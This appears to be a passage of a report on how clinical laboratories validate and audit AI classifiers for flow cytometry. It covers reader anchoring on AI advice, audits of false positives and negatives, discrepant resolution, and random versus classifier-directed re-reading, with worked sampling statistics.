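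Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, had 11 pathologists sort 80 liver cancers into two types. When the AI assistant was right, its help multiplied a pathologist's odds of a correct diagnosis by about 4.3. When it was wrong, the odds fell to about a quarter of what they were without help, and this happened to specialists too. A pathologist who is right 90% of the time alone would be right about 97% of the time with correct advice and 69% with wrong advice. The AI was less accurate than the pathologists it advised, and the group's overall improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

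Telling reviewers how accurate the software is may not help much. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi et al., 2022), 116 pathologists and students graded 12 prostate biopsies. They were 92% accurate with AI advice and 87% accurate without it, and information about the AI's accuracy and reasoning made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about practicing pathologists because, as CAP Today points out, the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group and did not verify credentials.

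Readers also differ in how they use the same software. In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues gave 20 pathologists an AI that scores a protein called HER2 in breast cancer. Some overruled it far more often than others, and the pathologists who were more accurate without the AI made better corrections. A laboratory that validates its software with its best readers may therefore overestimate how well review will work on an ordinary shift.

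The most dramatic results come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures do not come from any real product.

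A search found no comparable experiment with flow cytometry readers. The effect could be smaller in flow cytometry, because a technologist can check a suspicious population on several plots and compare it with the patient's earlier samples. It could also be larger for residual disease, where the reader looks for a few dozen events among a million that the software has already labeled.

The experiments also differ from a working laboratory in how often the software is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the AI in the liver study made mistakes on about 16% of cases. A good classifier would mislead readers on far fewer cases, but readers who almost never see it fail might check it less carefully. Only observing routine work can show which effect matters more. Such evidence has begun to appear in prostate pathology, where *An evaluation of artificial intelligence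 assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, a 2026 study, followed more than 1,000 cases at three British hospitals and examined workflow and human factors as well as diagnoses.

### How often flow cytometry readers disagree

Experts in flow cytometry disagree even when no software is involved. For residual B-lymphoblastic leukemia, reported agreement between human readers ranges from 74% to 93%. Training and common procedures help readers agree. Maurer-Granofszky, Schumich and colleagues (2021), in *An Extensive Quality Control and Quality Assurance (QC/QA) Program*, found that such a program significantly improved agreement among laboratories in an international network.

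Another multicenter study of the same disease, *Multicentric standardization of minimal/measurable residual disease in B‐cell precursor acute lymphoblastic leukaemia*, compared local laboratories with a central analysis. More than 85% of the results agreed, and disagreement was less common when more than 0.01% of the cells were leukemic. Two central analysts who followed the same strategy produced very similar measurements, with correlations above 0.95.

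People reading the same data can disagree about the markers as well as the diagnosis. In *Harmonization of Flow Cytometric Minimal Residual Disease Assessment in Multiple Myeloma*, operators at Polish centers classified the same data files, so their disagreements could not have come from differences in staining or instruments. They disagreed most often on CD27, CD81 and CD45, usually over whether to call a marker "positive" or "dim". The study also cites a European comparison in which laboratories fully agreed on residual myeloma in 19 of 20 samples.

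All of these studies concern residual disease, and most of the hard cases involve very few cells. The studies do not measure how often two experts disagree about whether an ordinary screening sample is normal. A laboratory would need that figure to compare a classifier with its own staff on normal cases.

Mayo's readers agreed much more often. Seheult and colleagues made four disguised copies of each of 14 old cases and gave all 56 files to four technologists, who corrected the network's labels. Two technologists reading the same positive sample reached the same result 98.75% of the time, and they always agreed on the negative samples. In a separate study of measurement precision, most of the disagreement came from one sample, in which two operators set the boundary between debris and living cells differently, though both called the sample positive.

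This test was small, with only 14 cases from one laboratory. The technologists also all started from the same labels, which would tend to make their answers more alike whether the labels were right or wrong. In the throat biopsy study, the AI raised agreement between pairs of pathologists from 0.62 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gain came from better diagnoses, but some of the answers they agreed on were wrong. When four reviewers have all seen the same score, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had read the case without it.

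### Reading before or after seeing the score

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the software's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

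| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of AI-flagged findings that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

Reading first made people somewhat less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The differences are small and the study had few participants, so the figures are imprecise. Surprisingly, the extra step took no more time.

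Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 answers afterward. When their first answer disagreed with the AI's, they revised it about 5% of the time. Answering first protects the reader's independence, but it loses much of the software's benefit, since the AI in this study was more accurate than the radiologists overall. A laboratory that wants a second opinion to catch missed cancers would have to require some action, such as review by a colleague, when the reader and the software disagree.

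How the software displays its answer also matters. The AI gave every finding a confidence level and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that cutoff but only 20% of those just below it. The AI's confidence was almost the same in both groups of findings, so the triangle seems to have had a large influence. Among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the output, the figures were 40% and 25%. ARUP's urgent flag also uses a cutoff.

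Fogliato and colleagues found little anchoring on findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined them more carefully. This is somewhat reassuring for acute leukemia. But anchoring was strongest on findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree, and almost absent on the rest. If flow cytometry readers behave similarly, they would be most likely to follow the software on dim markers and very small populations, where they already disagree.

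ARUP could easily have its pathologists read each case before they see the score, at least for non-urgent cases. At Mayo, technologists would first have to gate each case by hand, which would erase most of the lab's time savings. Mayo could hide the labels on a small share of cases and compare those readings with the assisted ones. This would take a few extra hours a year and show how often the labels change its readers' answers.

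### One human reader for predicted-normal cases

ARUP plans to send predicted-normal cases straight to the pathologist, which would make the pathologist's independence more important. Today, the technologist's and pathologist's readings are not fully independent, because the pathologist sees plots that the technologist has already gated. But the technologist looks at the data before anyone has called the case normal. Under the plan, the software would make that first judgment, and only the pathologist could correct it.

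ARUP wants the change so that technologists can spend more time on abnormal cases, where the details affect treatment. A pathologist would still review every case. Aimal Aziz, ARUP's supervisor of flow cytometry, says the laboratory does not use AI tools to make diagnoses. ARUP sets performance thresholds that a model must meet before use, and freezes the model after validation so it cannot change.

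The pathologist's task would still change. If the software works as well as ARUP expects, almost every case on this route will be normal, and a pathologist might sign hundreds before seeing a mistake. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw only ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Hiding the software's prediction would not help much, because the pathologist could guess it from the absence of a technologist's analysis.

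Before relying on the new route, ARUP could measure the risk by slipping old cases with known disease into the predicted-normal list, especially cases the classifier had missed, and counting how many the pathologists catch. The same pathologists should also read similar cases after a technologist's review. The difference between the two results would show how much protection the technologist's review provides.

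## Auditing false positives and false negatives

A laboratory can slip missed cancers into a pathologist's list only if it knows which cases its classifier missed. To find them, it can run a retrospective audit, in which people review past cases where the classifier and the reference label disagreed and work out which was wrong, and why. ARUP has described only its false positives in detail, and Mayo only its false negatives.

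### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the classifier version, the threshold and the dates. A change to the version or threshold alters which cases the classifier gets wrong. ARUP stores the model version with every prediction, which makes this step easy.
2. List every disagreement, with false positives and false negatives separate.
3. Re-read the raw data and the report. The report shows whether the label matches what the pathologist wrote, and the data show whether the pathologist was right.
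4. Assign a cause to each case from a list agreed in advance. Useful causes include a wrong label, a result close to a cutoff, a different disease, a poor sample, information the classifier didn't have, and a plain mistake by the classifier.
5. Correct the wrong labels, but keep the old ones on record.
6. Recompute the measures and report them beside the original figures.

ARUP has built part of this into its monitoring dashboard. An expert can point at a case to see the report text and fix a wrong label in a web tool, and the dashboard reflects the correction within 12 hours. The last two steps need care, because correcting labels only where the classifier disagreed with them can make its performance look better than it is.

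### ARUP's 13 false positives

ARUP audited its AML classifier's live results from July 5, 2023 to March 20, 2024. In that time the classifier scored 8,753 blood and marrow samples and produced 13 apparent false positives. David Ng, a pathologist on the development team, re-read the data and the report for each.

| Finding on re-reading | Cases | Result of the audit |
|---|---:|---|
| AML, wrongly labeled as something else | 4 | True positive |
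| 8% to 14% myeloid blasts, below ARUP's 15% cutoff | 6 | False positive, borderline |
| Large plasma cell population (71% and 15%) | 2 | False positive, different disease |
| B-lymphoblastic leukemia | 1 | False positive, different disease |
| Healthy sample | 0 | |

The classifier was right in the first four cases, but the language model that turns ARUP's free-text reports into labels had misread the reports. The next six patients had fewer blasts than ARUP's rule requires, but a healthy marrow usually has under 5%, so most of them probably had some marrow disease. Blast counts from flow cytometry also differ from microscope counts, as Zuromski and colleagues point out, so a case just below the cutoff by one method could be above it by the other.

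In the remaining three cases, the classifier understandably confused one disease with another. The plasma cells carried CD117, a marker of immature cells, and had so little CD45 that they fell in the region of the plot where blasts appear. The lymphoblastic leukemia carried CD33, which is more typical of myeloid cells. It is also an acute leukemia, so moving the case up the queue did no harm.

The audit suggests that the urgent flag is rarely a false alarm, since pathologists who opened a flagged case nearly always found something seriously wrong. This finding doesn't help much in deciding whether to release normal cases unread, because a person would still review any false positive.

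Correcting the four labels barely changes the overall figures. Zuromski and colleagues report a live sensitivity of 69% and a precision of 93.9% for a slightly longer period, from mid-June 2023 to the end of April 2024. At that sensitivity, the 96 false negatives found in the audit correspond to about 214 true positives. Reclassifying the four false positives as true positives raises precision from about 94% to 96% and sensitivity by less than half a point.

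Counting the six borderline cases as AML would raise precision to about 99%, but the laboratory would then also have to count as AML every sample with 8% to 14% blasts that the classifier had scored as negative. Each of those samples would become a false negative, which would lower sensitivity.

### ARUP's 96 false negatives

Zuromski and colleagues give a count for each type of false positive (13 in total) but don't break down the 96 false negatives by cause. They write only one sentence about the false negatives, noting that some samples had few living cells, others had blast counts near the 15% cutoff, and the highest blast count was 40%.

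A sample with 40% blasts is far above the cutoff, with 100,000 blasts in a tube of 250,000 events. The classifier may have misclassified it because the sample was in poor condition or because the leukemia looked unlike those in the training data. A quality check could send a poor sample to a human reviewer, but it would not help with an unusual leukemia in a good sample.

If ARUP ever wanted to release cases without human review, these 96 misses would be the most important cases in the audit. ARUP would need the blast count, cell viability, leukemia type and score for each one, and could use the scores to work out how many a lower threshold would have caught.

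Some of the 96 may be label errors. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated evaluations in which a language model extracts the reference labels from reports and sometimes gets them wrong. In one scenario, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had a disease, and the language model also labeled 10% of the healthy patients as diseased. A perfect classifier would call those 900 healthy patients negative, but the evaluation would count them as misses, so the classifier's apparent sensitivity would be only 53%.

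The rarer the disease, the fewer wrong labels it takes to make a classifier's sensitivity look too low. AML makes up about 3.5% of the samples in ARUP's audit. If the language model had wrongly labeled just 20 of the roughly 8,400 other samples as AML, and the classifier had called all 20 negative, they would account for a fifth of the false negatives, and the classifier's real sensitivity would be about 74%. ARUP's staff review the labels, which should catch many such errors, but Zuromski and colleagues do not report how many of the 96 false negatives had a wrong label.

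ARUP's check for demographic bias has a related weakness. Zuromski and colleagues found that the classifier was at least 95% accurate in every age, sex and race group, and concluded that there was no hidden bias. But a program that never flagged anything would be about 96.5% accurate on these samples. Sensitivity in each group would be a much better test, although some groups would have very few leukemias. Race was also missing for 47% of the samples.

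### Right about the cells, wrong about the order

In the 2020 trial of add-on panels, 14 of the 17 false positives came from patients with an earlier diagnosis that the classifier was not given. The reference label was whether the laboratory had ordered the panel, and a laboratory has less reason to order it when it already knows which lymphoma the patient has. The classifier may therefore have correctly detected abnormal cells in many of the 14 cases and still wrongly predicted that the panel would be ordered.

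To fix this, the laboratory would have to give the classifier the patient's history or stop running it on patients with a known diagnosis. More training on cell data would not help. Without the 14 false alarms, PPV would have been 18 out of 21, or 86%. That is a best case, since some of the 18 correct alerts may also have come from returning patients.

*Potential for Process Improvement of Clinical Flow Cytometry* reports that overall accuracy was 94% both on the older validation cases and in live use, so it did not reveal that the classifier had become worse at separating cases that needed the panel from those that did not. In validation, the classifier scored a case that needed the panel higher than one that did not 95% of the time, but in live use this fell to 89%.

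Re-reading can't settle some disagreements. *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis* (2026) describes models that search hospital records for a blood cancer that scars the bone marrow. Two panels of physicians reviewed 150 apparent false positives. Among the patients whom every model had flagged, five had a confirmed diagnosis that was missing from the billing codes used as labels, and biopsies had ruled out the disease in 41. Another 72 had never had the tests needed to confirm or rule it out. An audit needs a separate category for these untested patients, because counting them as healthy would treat missing tests as negative results.

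### What Mayo's network missed

In Mayo's 874 live cases, the network had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 59%. Together with the other published figures, these rates imply about 170 false positives, which Seheult and colleagues do not break down by cause.

They do describe the 13 positive cases that the network missed:

- Five were B-cell disorders without CD5, a protein that CLL cells normally carry.
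- Seven had CD5 but otherwise didn't look like CLL. Their CD20 and CD22 were brighter than usual, CD43 was weak or absent, and four of them also lacked CD200.
- One was a typical CLL that fell three cells short of the cutoff.

So 12 of the 13 were unlike the disease the network had learned to find. This is much more useful than the sensitivity figure because it shows which kinds of cases the network needs more of in training and reviewers should look out for. Mayo's alerts for unfamiliar samples also picked up some cases like these.

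Human readers may have the same weakness. When Mayo re-read a random sample of its finished negative reports, the one miss it found was also a CD5-negative case. One case is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that technologists will catch the unusual cases that the network misses.

*Automated quantification of measurable residual disease* (Bazinet, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with different software at MD Anderson Cancer Center. AI-assisted analysis correctly classified 96% of cases as positive or negative for residual CLL, but it did worse on atypical CLL and on samples with no normal B cells left. The software's measurements could differ from the expert's by roughly a factor of ten across all samples, but by only a factor of two when the researchers excluded the difficult cases. A laboratory could expect the closer agreement only if it could recognize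 and divert such cases beforehand.

An audit that sorts cases only into positive and negative can overlook large errors. In some of Mayo's live cases, the network detected residual disease but put it below 0.1% of white blood cells, while the corrected result was above 1%. These cases count as true positives because the network detected at least 20 abnormal cells. Mayo can still find such errors because its software compares the network's label for each event with the technologist's final label.

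### Cases that both got wrong

Reviewing only the cases where the classifier and the pathologist disagree will not reveal a cancer that both missed. Correcting only those cases can also move an accuracy estimate further from the true value. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), calls this practice "discrepant resolution" and advises against using it to estimate accuracy.

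The FDA gives an invented example in which 220 people each take a new test and an older, imperfect one. The tests agree on 211 people and disagree on nine. An investigator then gives those nine a definitive test and finds that the new test was right for eight of them. The investigator corrects the older test's eight wrong results and recalculates.

| | Original comparison | After correcting disagreements | Truth |
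|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People counted as diseased | 44 | 46 | 51 |
| Of these, positive on the new test | 40 | 45 | 44 |
| Apparent or true sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

The original estimate was about five points too high, and re-checking only the people on whom the tests disagreed raised the error to more than eleven points. Both tests had missed the same six diseased people, and nobody re-checked them because the tests agreed. Re-checking disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA observes that even a coin flip in place of the definitive test would improve the apparent agreement.

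In ARUP's audit, the classifier corresponds to the new test and the label to the old one, so correcting the four wrong labels has the same flaw on a small scale. Those four were mislabeled AML cases that the classifier flagged. If it flags mislabeled AML at the same 69% rate as other AML, there were about six mislabeled AML cases in all. ARUP would have counted the other two as true negatives, and a review of disagreements would miss them.

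Those two patients would still have received correct reports, because only the label was wrong. A leukemia that the pathologist overlooked would be far more serious. If the classifier had flagged one, it would have appeared among the 13 false positives, but Ng reports no such case. This audit could not have found a leukemia that both the pathologist and the classifier missed.

The FDA recommends publishing the original comparison and reporting any re-checks separately. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026), a study of a test for respiratory infections, follows this approach. It reports that a third test, run on 86 disagreements, agreed with the new test in 55, but it does not use this result to reclassify any sample.

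### When the reader has seen the score

Mayo's technologists set the reference label by correcting the network's output, so the live sensitivity of 97% is probably too high. Precision may also be too high, since any false cluster they accepted counted as a true positive. The FDA warns that comparing a test with a procedure that already uses its result tends to overstate agreement.

This effect can be large when the reference comes entirely from a machine. *False Confidence* (2026) examines software that outlines neck bones on medical images. The same predictions for 76 images scored 0.897 against expert outlines and 0.973 against a related model's outlines, on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels and made similar mistakes, so the second comparison counted many of those mistakes as correct. Mayo's technologists correct the network's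 labels by hand, so the inflation there should be smaller, but Mayo hasn't measured it.

ARUP's validation figure of 77% avoids this problem. The samples predate the classifier's launch, so no pathologist had seen its score. The urgent flag could have raised the live figure, but that figure was lower, at 69%. Any upward bias was therefore too small to offset the other causes of the decline. A flag would also be unlikely to change the diagnosis in a clear case of AML.

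A flag is more likely to influence the final diagnosis in borderline cases. A flag on a sample with 14% blasts might prompt a closer look and an add-on panel, leading to an AML label that an identical unflagged sample might not receive. There is some evidence that alerts prompt more testing. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that clinicians ordered tests in 74% of the four-hour windows after an alarm from BEACON, a hospital warning system, compared with 60% of randomly chosen windows. Patients who set off an alarm may have been sicker, so the alarm may not explain the whole difference.

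A laboratory can use silent running, in which the classifier scores live cases but the people reporting them can't see its output, so their reports provide independent labels. Once the classifier is in use, auditors can re-read cases without seeing the score, the label or the original report. Ng had helped to develop the classifier and knew that it had flagged all 13 cases he reviewed. A reader from outside the team, given the same cases mixed with ordinary ones, would provide stronger evidence.

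But blind readers may disagree with one another. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. The AI was trained on the same public set of labels that the researchers first used to score the students. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy was 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it.

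The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. This panel considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the AI raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The study had too few images to establish that the real benefit was smaller than it first seemed. But much of the original gain came from images the panel could not call, and the three readers' independent grades had agreed only slightly better than chance. A flow cytometry panel might have similar trouble with blast counts near a cutoff, and a laboratory should then report its results twice, with the uncertain cases counted first as above the cutoff and then as below it.

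### Re-reading some of the agreements

To find errors that the classifier and the label share, reviewers have to re-read some of the cases on which the two agree. Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* for a classifier that sorts images of white blood cells into 13 types. Hematologists reviewed all 1,789 images on which the classifier and the label disagreed, and a random sample of 1,954 on which the two agreed.

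| | Disagreements | Sampled agreements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images reviewed | 1,789 | 1,954 |
| Label wrong | 54.5% | 8.0% |
| Model wrong, label right | 34.9% | n/a |
| Ambiguous | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Both right | n/a | 85.6% |

Disagreements between the model and the label were the best place to look for wrong labels, but most of the wrong labels were probably among the images where the two agreed. The model disagreed with the label on 1,457 of about 33,000 training images, and the hematologists found that 803 of those labels were wrong. If even 3% of the other labels were wrong, that would add more than 900. The 8% in the sample can't be applied directly to the whole set, because Gitau and colleagues drew the sample by cell type and some types are much more common than others.

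The sampled agreements came from images the model had trained on, so it may have learned some of the wrong labels, which makes shared errors more likely than on new cases. The study also concerns single cells, and a few mislabeled cells would not necessarily change a patient's diagnosis. Still, the labeling errors were not random. When the label was "lymphocyte" and the model predicted "blast", the label was often wrong, but when the label was "blast" and the model predicted "lymphocyte", the model was often wrong.

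A laboratory can use such a sample to correct its accuracy figures. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out the method. The auditor divides the cases into four groups, according to whether the classifier and the label are each positive or negative, and takes a random sample from each group for definitive testing. Multiplying each group's size by the diseased share of its sample gives an estimate of the diseased cases in that group. Corrected sensitivity is then

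sensitivity = diseased cases in the two classifier-positive groups ÷ diseased cases in all four groups.

In an invented example of 3,000 samples, the uncorrected sensitivity was 90%. Definitive tests on 200 samples from each group raised the estimate to 95.6%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. A design that gave every sample the definitive test would have needed about 1,450 tests, instead of 800, to reach the same precision.

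That example assumes a disease present in about two-thirds of samples and a test that is always right. No such test exists for every flow cytometry case, but genetic results and the patient's later course can confirm or rule out disease in many of them. The later course should be especially useful for AML, because untreated acute leukemia usually makes a patient ill quickly. A reference laboratory like ARUP would have to get that information from the hospitals that sent the samples.

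The harder problem is that missed cases are rare. In ARUP's audit, both the classifier and the label were negative for AML in about 8,430 samples. Suppose auditors re-read 500 of these at random and found no AML. They could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 50 cases remained among the 8,430, and the classifier's sensitivity could still be as low as 59%. To bring the upper limit on missed cases below ten, they would have to re-read about 2,500 samples and find none.

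## Random sampling compared with classifier-directed review

Re-reading 2,500 samples to rule out ten missed leukemias is slow because nearly all of the samples will be negative. A laboratory can find more errors per hour with directed review, in which people re-read the cases that a classifier picks as most likely to be wrong. But random sampling can show how many errors remain among the other cases, which directed review can't do. MD Anderson Cancer Center and the Mayo Clinic have both published results from random sampling.

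### Random re-reading at MD Anderson

MD Anderson's program selects cases for review at random and doesn't use a classifier. *Advancing Diagnostic Accuracy and Quality of Patient Care* (Wang, Fang and Ok, 2025) describes three years in which staff cross-read cases from several complex flow cytometry panels. The readers agreed completely on 6,028 of 6,166 cases (97.7%). They found minor discrepancies in 120 cases (2.0%) and major ones in 18 (0.3%), and all of these needed a correction.

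The program therefore found one major discrepancy for every 343 re-reads. Because it found only 18, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7 to 4.6 per 1,000. The rate of missed cancers was probably lower, because the sample was not limited to negative reports and some of the major discrepancies may have been false positives.

The discrepancy rate fell from 4% in the first six months to 1.5% in the last six. Wang and colleagues credit the program with making readers more accurate. That is plausible, and because cases were selected at random, easier cases are unlikely to explain the drop. But readers who discuss every disagreement may also come to share habits, which would lower the discrepancy rate even if those habits were wrong.

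The true error rate could also be higher than 2.3%. According to *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, second reviews within one institution probably understate errors because the reviewer often knows the original diagnosis. The paper cites a survey of 72 institutions in which second reviewers disagreed with 6.7% of anatomic pathology diagnoses, though most of these diagnoses involved other kinds of specimen.

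Among MD Anderson's five most-reviewed panels, the mature T-cell panel had the most discrepancies and the panel for myelodysplastic syndromes (a group of bone marrow cancers) had the fewest. A laboratory could therefore re-read a larger share of its T-cell cases, a simple form of directed review that needs no software.

### Mayo's sampling plan

Mayo samples only its negative reports, much as cytology laboratories re-screen some negative cervical smears. It uses acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample has few enough defects.

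Seheult and colleagues expected about 74 negative CLL reports a month, or 444 in six months. Each month, senior staff who were not involved in the original analysis re-read 14 of them, or 84 per six-month batch. The batch passes if they find no more than one missed case. If they find more, Mayo investigates and considers retraining the network. In the first batch, from May to November 2024, they found one missed case.

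Mayo chose these numbers to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the negative reports are right. The 444 reports meet that standard if at most 22 are wrong (at least 95.05% right), but not if 23 are wrong (94.8% right). The plan therefore has to make it unlikely that a batch with 23 wrong reports will pass.

Such a batch passes if the sample contains none or one of the 23. For the sample to contain none, all 23 must be among the 360 reports that nobody re-reads. The probability of that is

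360/444 × 359/443 × 358/442 × … × 338/422 = 0.7%.

The general formula is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when an inspector draws items from a batch without putting them back. If *D* reports in the batch are wrong, the probability that the sample contains exactly *k* of them is

C(*D*, *k*) × C(444 − *D*, 84 − *k*) ÷ C(444, 84),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 23 wrong reports, the probability of finding exactly one is 4.0%. Adding the 0.7% gives a 4.7% chance that the batch passes, just under the 5% that Mayo was willing to accept. A sample of 83 would also have been enough, but 84 divides evenly into 14 a month.

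The same formula gives the chance of passing for other batches.

| Wrong reports among 444 | Share of reports that are right | Chance that the batch passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 99.5% | 96% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 76% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 41% |
| 15 | 96.6% | 19% |
| 23 | 94.8% | 4.7% |

Mayo's result supports the claim that at least 95% of its negative reports were right. But 95% is a low standard for a cancer test, since it allows up to 22 patients with missed disease every six months. The best single estimate is much lower, at about five errors in 444 reports, based on one error in 84.

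Mayo also reported roughly 430 positive cases in that period. If it missed another five positive cases, the combined sensitivity of the network and the technologist was about 99%. If it missed 22, the sensitivity was about 95%. The sampling does not measure the network's performance alone, because a technologist had already corrected its labels in every case.

The plan also does not reliably detect a rise in errors. If the number of missed cases doubled from five to ten, the batch would still pass 41% of the time. A batch with only five wrong reports would trigger an investigation about a quarter of the time.

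All of this assumes that the re-readers catch every missed case in the sample. Re-readers who know the sampling plan know that every case was originally reported as negative, which may make them less watchful. If they overlooked one in five missed cases, a batch with 23 wrong reports would pass 11% of the time instead of 4.7%. Adding known positive cases to the sample would show how many the re-readers miss.

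If each re-read takes 10.5 minutes, Mayo's average for a manual analysis, the program takes about 29 hours a year, much less than the 158 hours that the network saves.

### The rule of three

By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 100 randomly chosen reports is therefore still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

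The rule approximates the highest error rate *p* at which a sample of *n* re-reads would still have a 5% chance of finding no errors. Each re-read finds no error with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996.

By this rule, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 negative reports are wrong takes about 3,000 re-reads with no errors, or about 18 years at Mayo's pace of 168 a year. Even if Mayo re-read every negative report, it would need more than three years to reach 3,000. If it found a single error, it would need about 4,700 re-reads, or 28 years at the current pace.

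The laboratory would also need a true error rate well below the limit it wanted to prove. If 1 in 2,000 reports were wrong, it would have only a 22% chance of finding no errors in 3,000 re-reads. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 74%.

Larger laboratories could do this much faster. ARUP receives 3,000 screening samples in about three months, and MD Anderson re-read more than 2,000 cases a year. But MD Anderson's rate of major discrepancies was 2.9 per 1,000, which suggests that a limit of 1 in 1,000 may be stricter than expert readers achieve now.

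The rule of three applies only if the laboratory fixes its method before counting errors. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cautionary example. Its model, BRAVE, scores digitized slides of breast tissue, and one proposed use was to exclude low-risk biopsies from routine review. The researchers used 168 test biopsies to set a threshold so that none of the roughly 140 cases below it were cancer. The rule of three would put the error rate in that group below about 2.1%, but that bound is not valid because the threshold was chosen to produce zero errors in those same cases.

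Xu and colleagues then ran the model silently on 882 new biopsies from the same hospital. About 678 fell below the threshold, and about 32 of those (4.7%) were cancer. Excluding all the biopsies below the threshold from review would have left 15% of the cancers unread. The 2.1% limit failed partly because the threshold had been chosen to give zero errors on those same 140 cases. Cancer was also more common among the new biopsies (24%) than in the data used to develop the model (16%).

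### Finding 14 missed cases instead of one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has 10,000 negative reports, of which 20 are wrong, and enough staff time to re-read 500. It could choose the 500 at random or choose those with the highest classifier scores. Suppose also that 14 of the 20 missed cases are among the 500 with the highest scores.

| | 500 at random | 500 highest-scored |
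|---|---:|---:|
| Missed cases found, on average | 1 | 14 |
| Re-reads per missed case found | 500 | 36 |
| Missed cases left in the other 9,500 reports | 19 | 6 |

The random sample would contain no missed cases 36% of the time. To find 14 missed cases by random sampling, the laboratory would have to re-read about 7,000 reports. Directed review is better for patients, since 14 of them would get a corrected report, compared with one under random sampling.

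But the laboratory would not know that there were 20 missed cases in total. It would estimate 280 if it treated the top 500 as a typical sample and scaled up, or 14 if it assumed that the top 500 contained every missed case. Re-reading the top 500 would also turn up 14 missed cases if there were 100 in total and the other 86 had low scores.

The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. If directed review found 14 missed cases one year and seven the next, the pathologists might have improved, or the classifier might have become worse at ranking cases, perhaps because a new reagent had changed the data. With random sampling, a change in the classifier can't cause a fall in the error rate, because the classifier doesn't affect which cases people re-read.

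Directed review is weakest when the classifier and the readers miss the same kinds of disease. At Mayo, both have missed CD5-negative disorders, so if Mayo had used the network's output to choose cases for re-reading, it might have passed over some of the cases its technologists were most likely to miss. A random sample gives every missed case the same chance of being found.

### Combining the two

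A laboratory can get most of the benefit of both methods by re-reading the highest-scored cases and a random sample of the rest. In the invented example, it would re-read the top 500 and then 500 of the other 9,500. Each case in the random sample stands for 19 cases in the remainder, because 9,500 divided by 500 is 19. The estimated total is then

missed cases in the top 500 + 19 × missed cases in the random sample.

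The first part contributes 14 to the estimate. The remainder contains six missed cases. The random sample would include none of them 72% of the time, giving an estimate of 14, and one of them 24% of the time, giving an estimate of 33. Occasionally it would include two or more, giving an estimate of at least 52. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 20, the correct number.

Hawkins and colleagues use the same kind of weighting in their method for correcting a classifier's accuracy figures. The weighting also works with more than two groups. A laboratory could re-read every case in the top group, one in five in a middle group and one in 50 in the lowest, and count each error found as one, five or 50 errors, respectively. It must sample some cases from the lowest group, or the estimate will leave out any errors there.

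The combined method compares well with spending all 1,000 re-reads on random sampling.

| | 1,000 at random | Top 500 plus 500 at random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed cases found, on average | 2 | 14.3 |
| Average estimate of the total | 20 | 20 |
| Typical error of the estimate (standard deviation) | 13 | 10 |

The combined method finds seven times as many missed cases as a simple random sample, and its estimate is slightly more precise because the laboratory has counted most of the errors directly. But if the classifier ranked cases no better than chance, the laboratory would find only about two missed cases, and the estimate would be less precise than one from a simple random sample.

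Either way, 1,000 re-reads give only a rough estimate. If the random part of the combined sample contains no missed cases, the remainder could still contain as many as 55, about what the rule of three gives (3/500 × 9,500 = 57). Re-reading 1,900 cases from the remainder instead of 500 would reduce the typical error of the estimate from 10 cases to 5.

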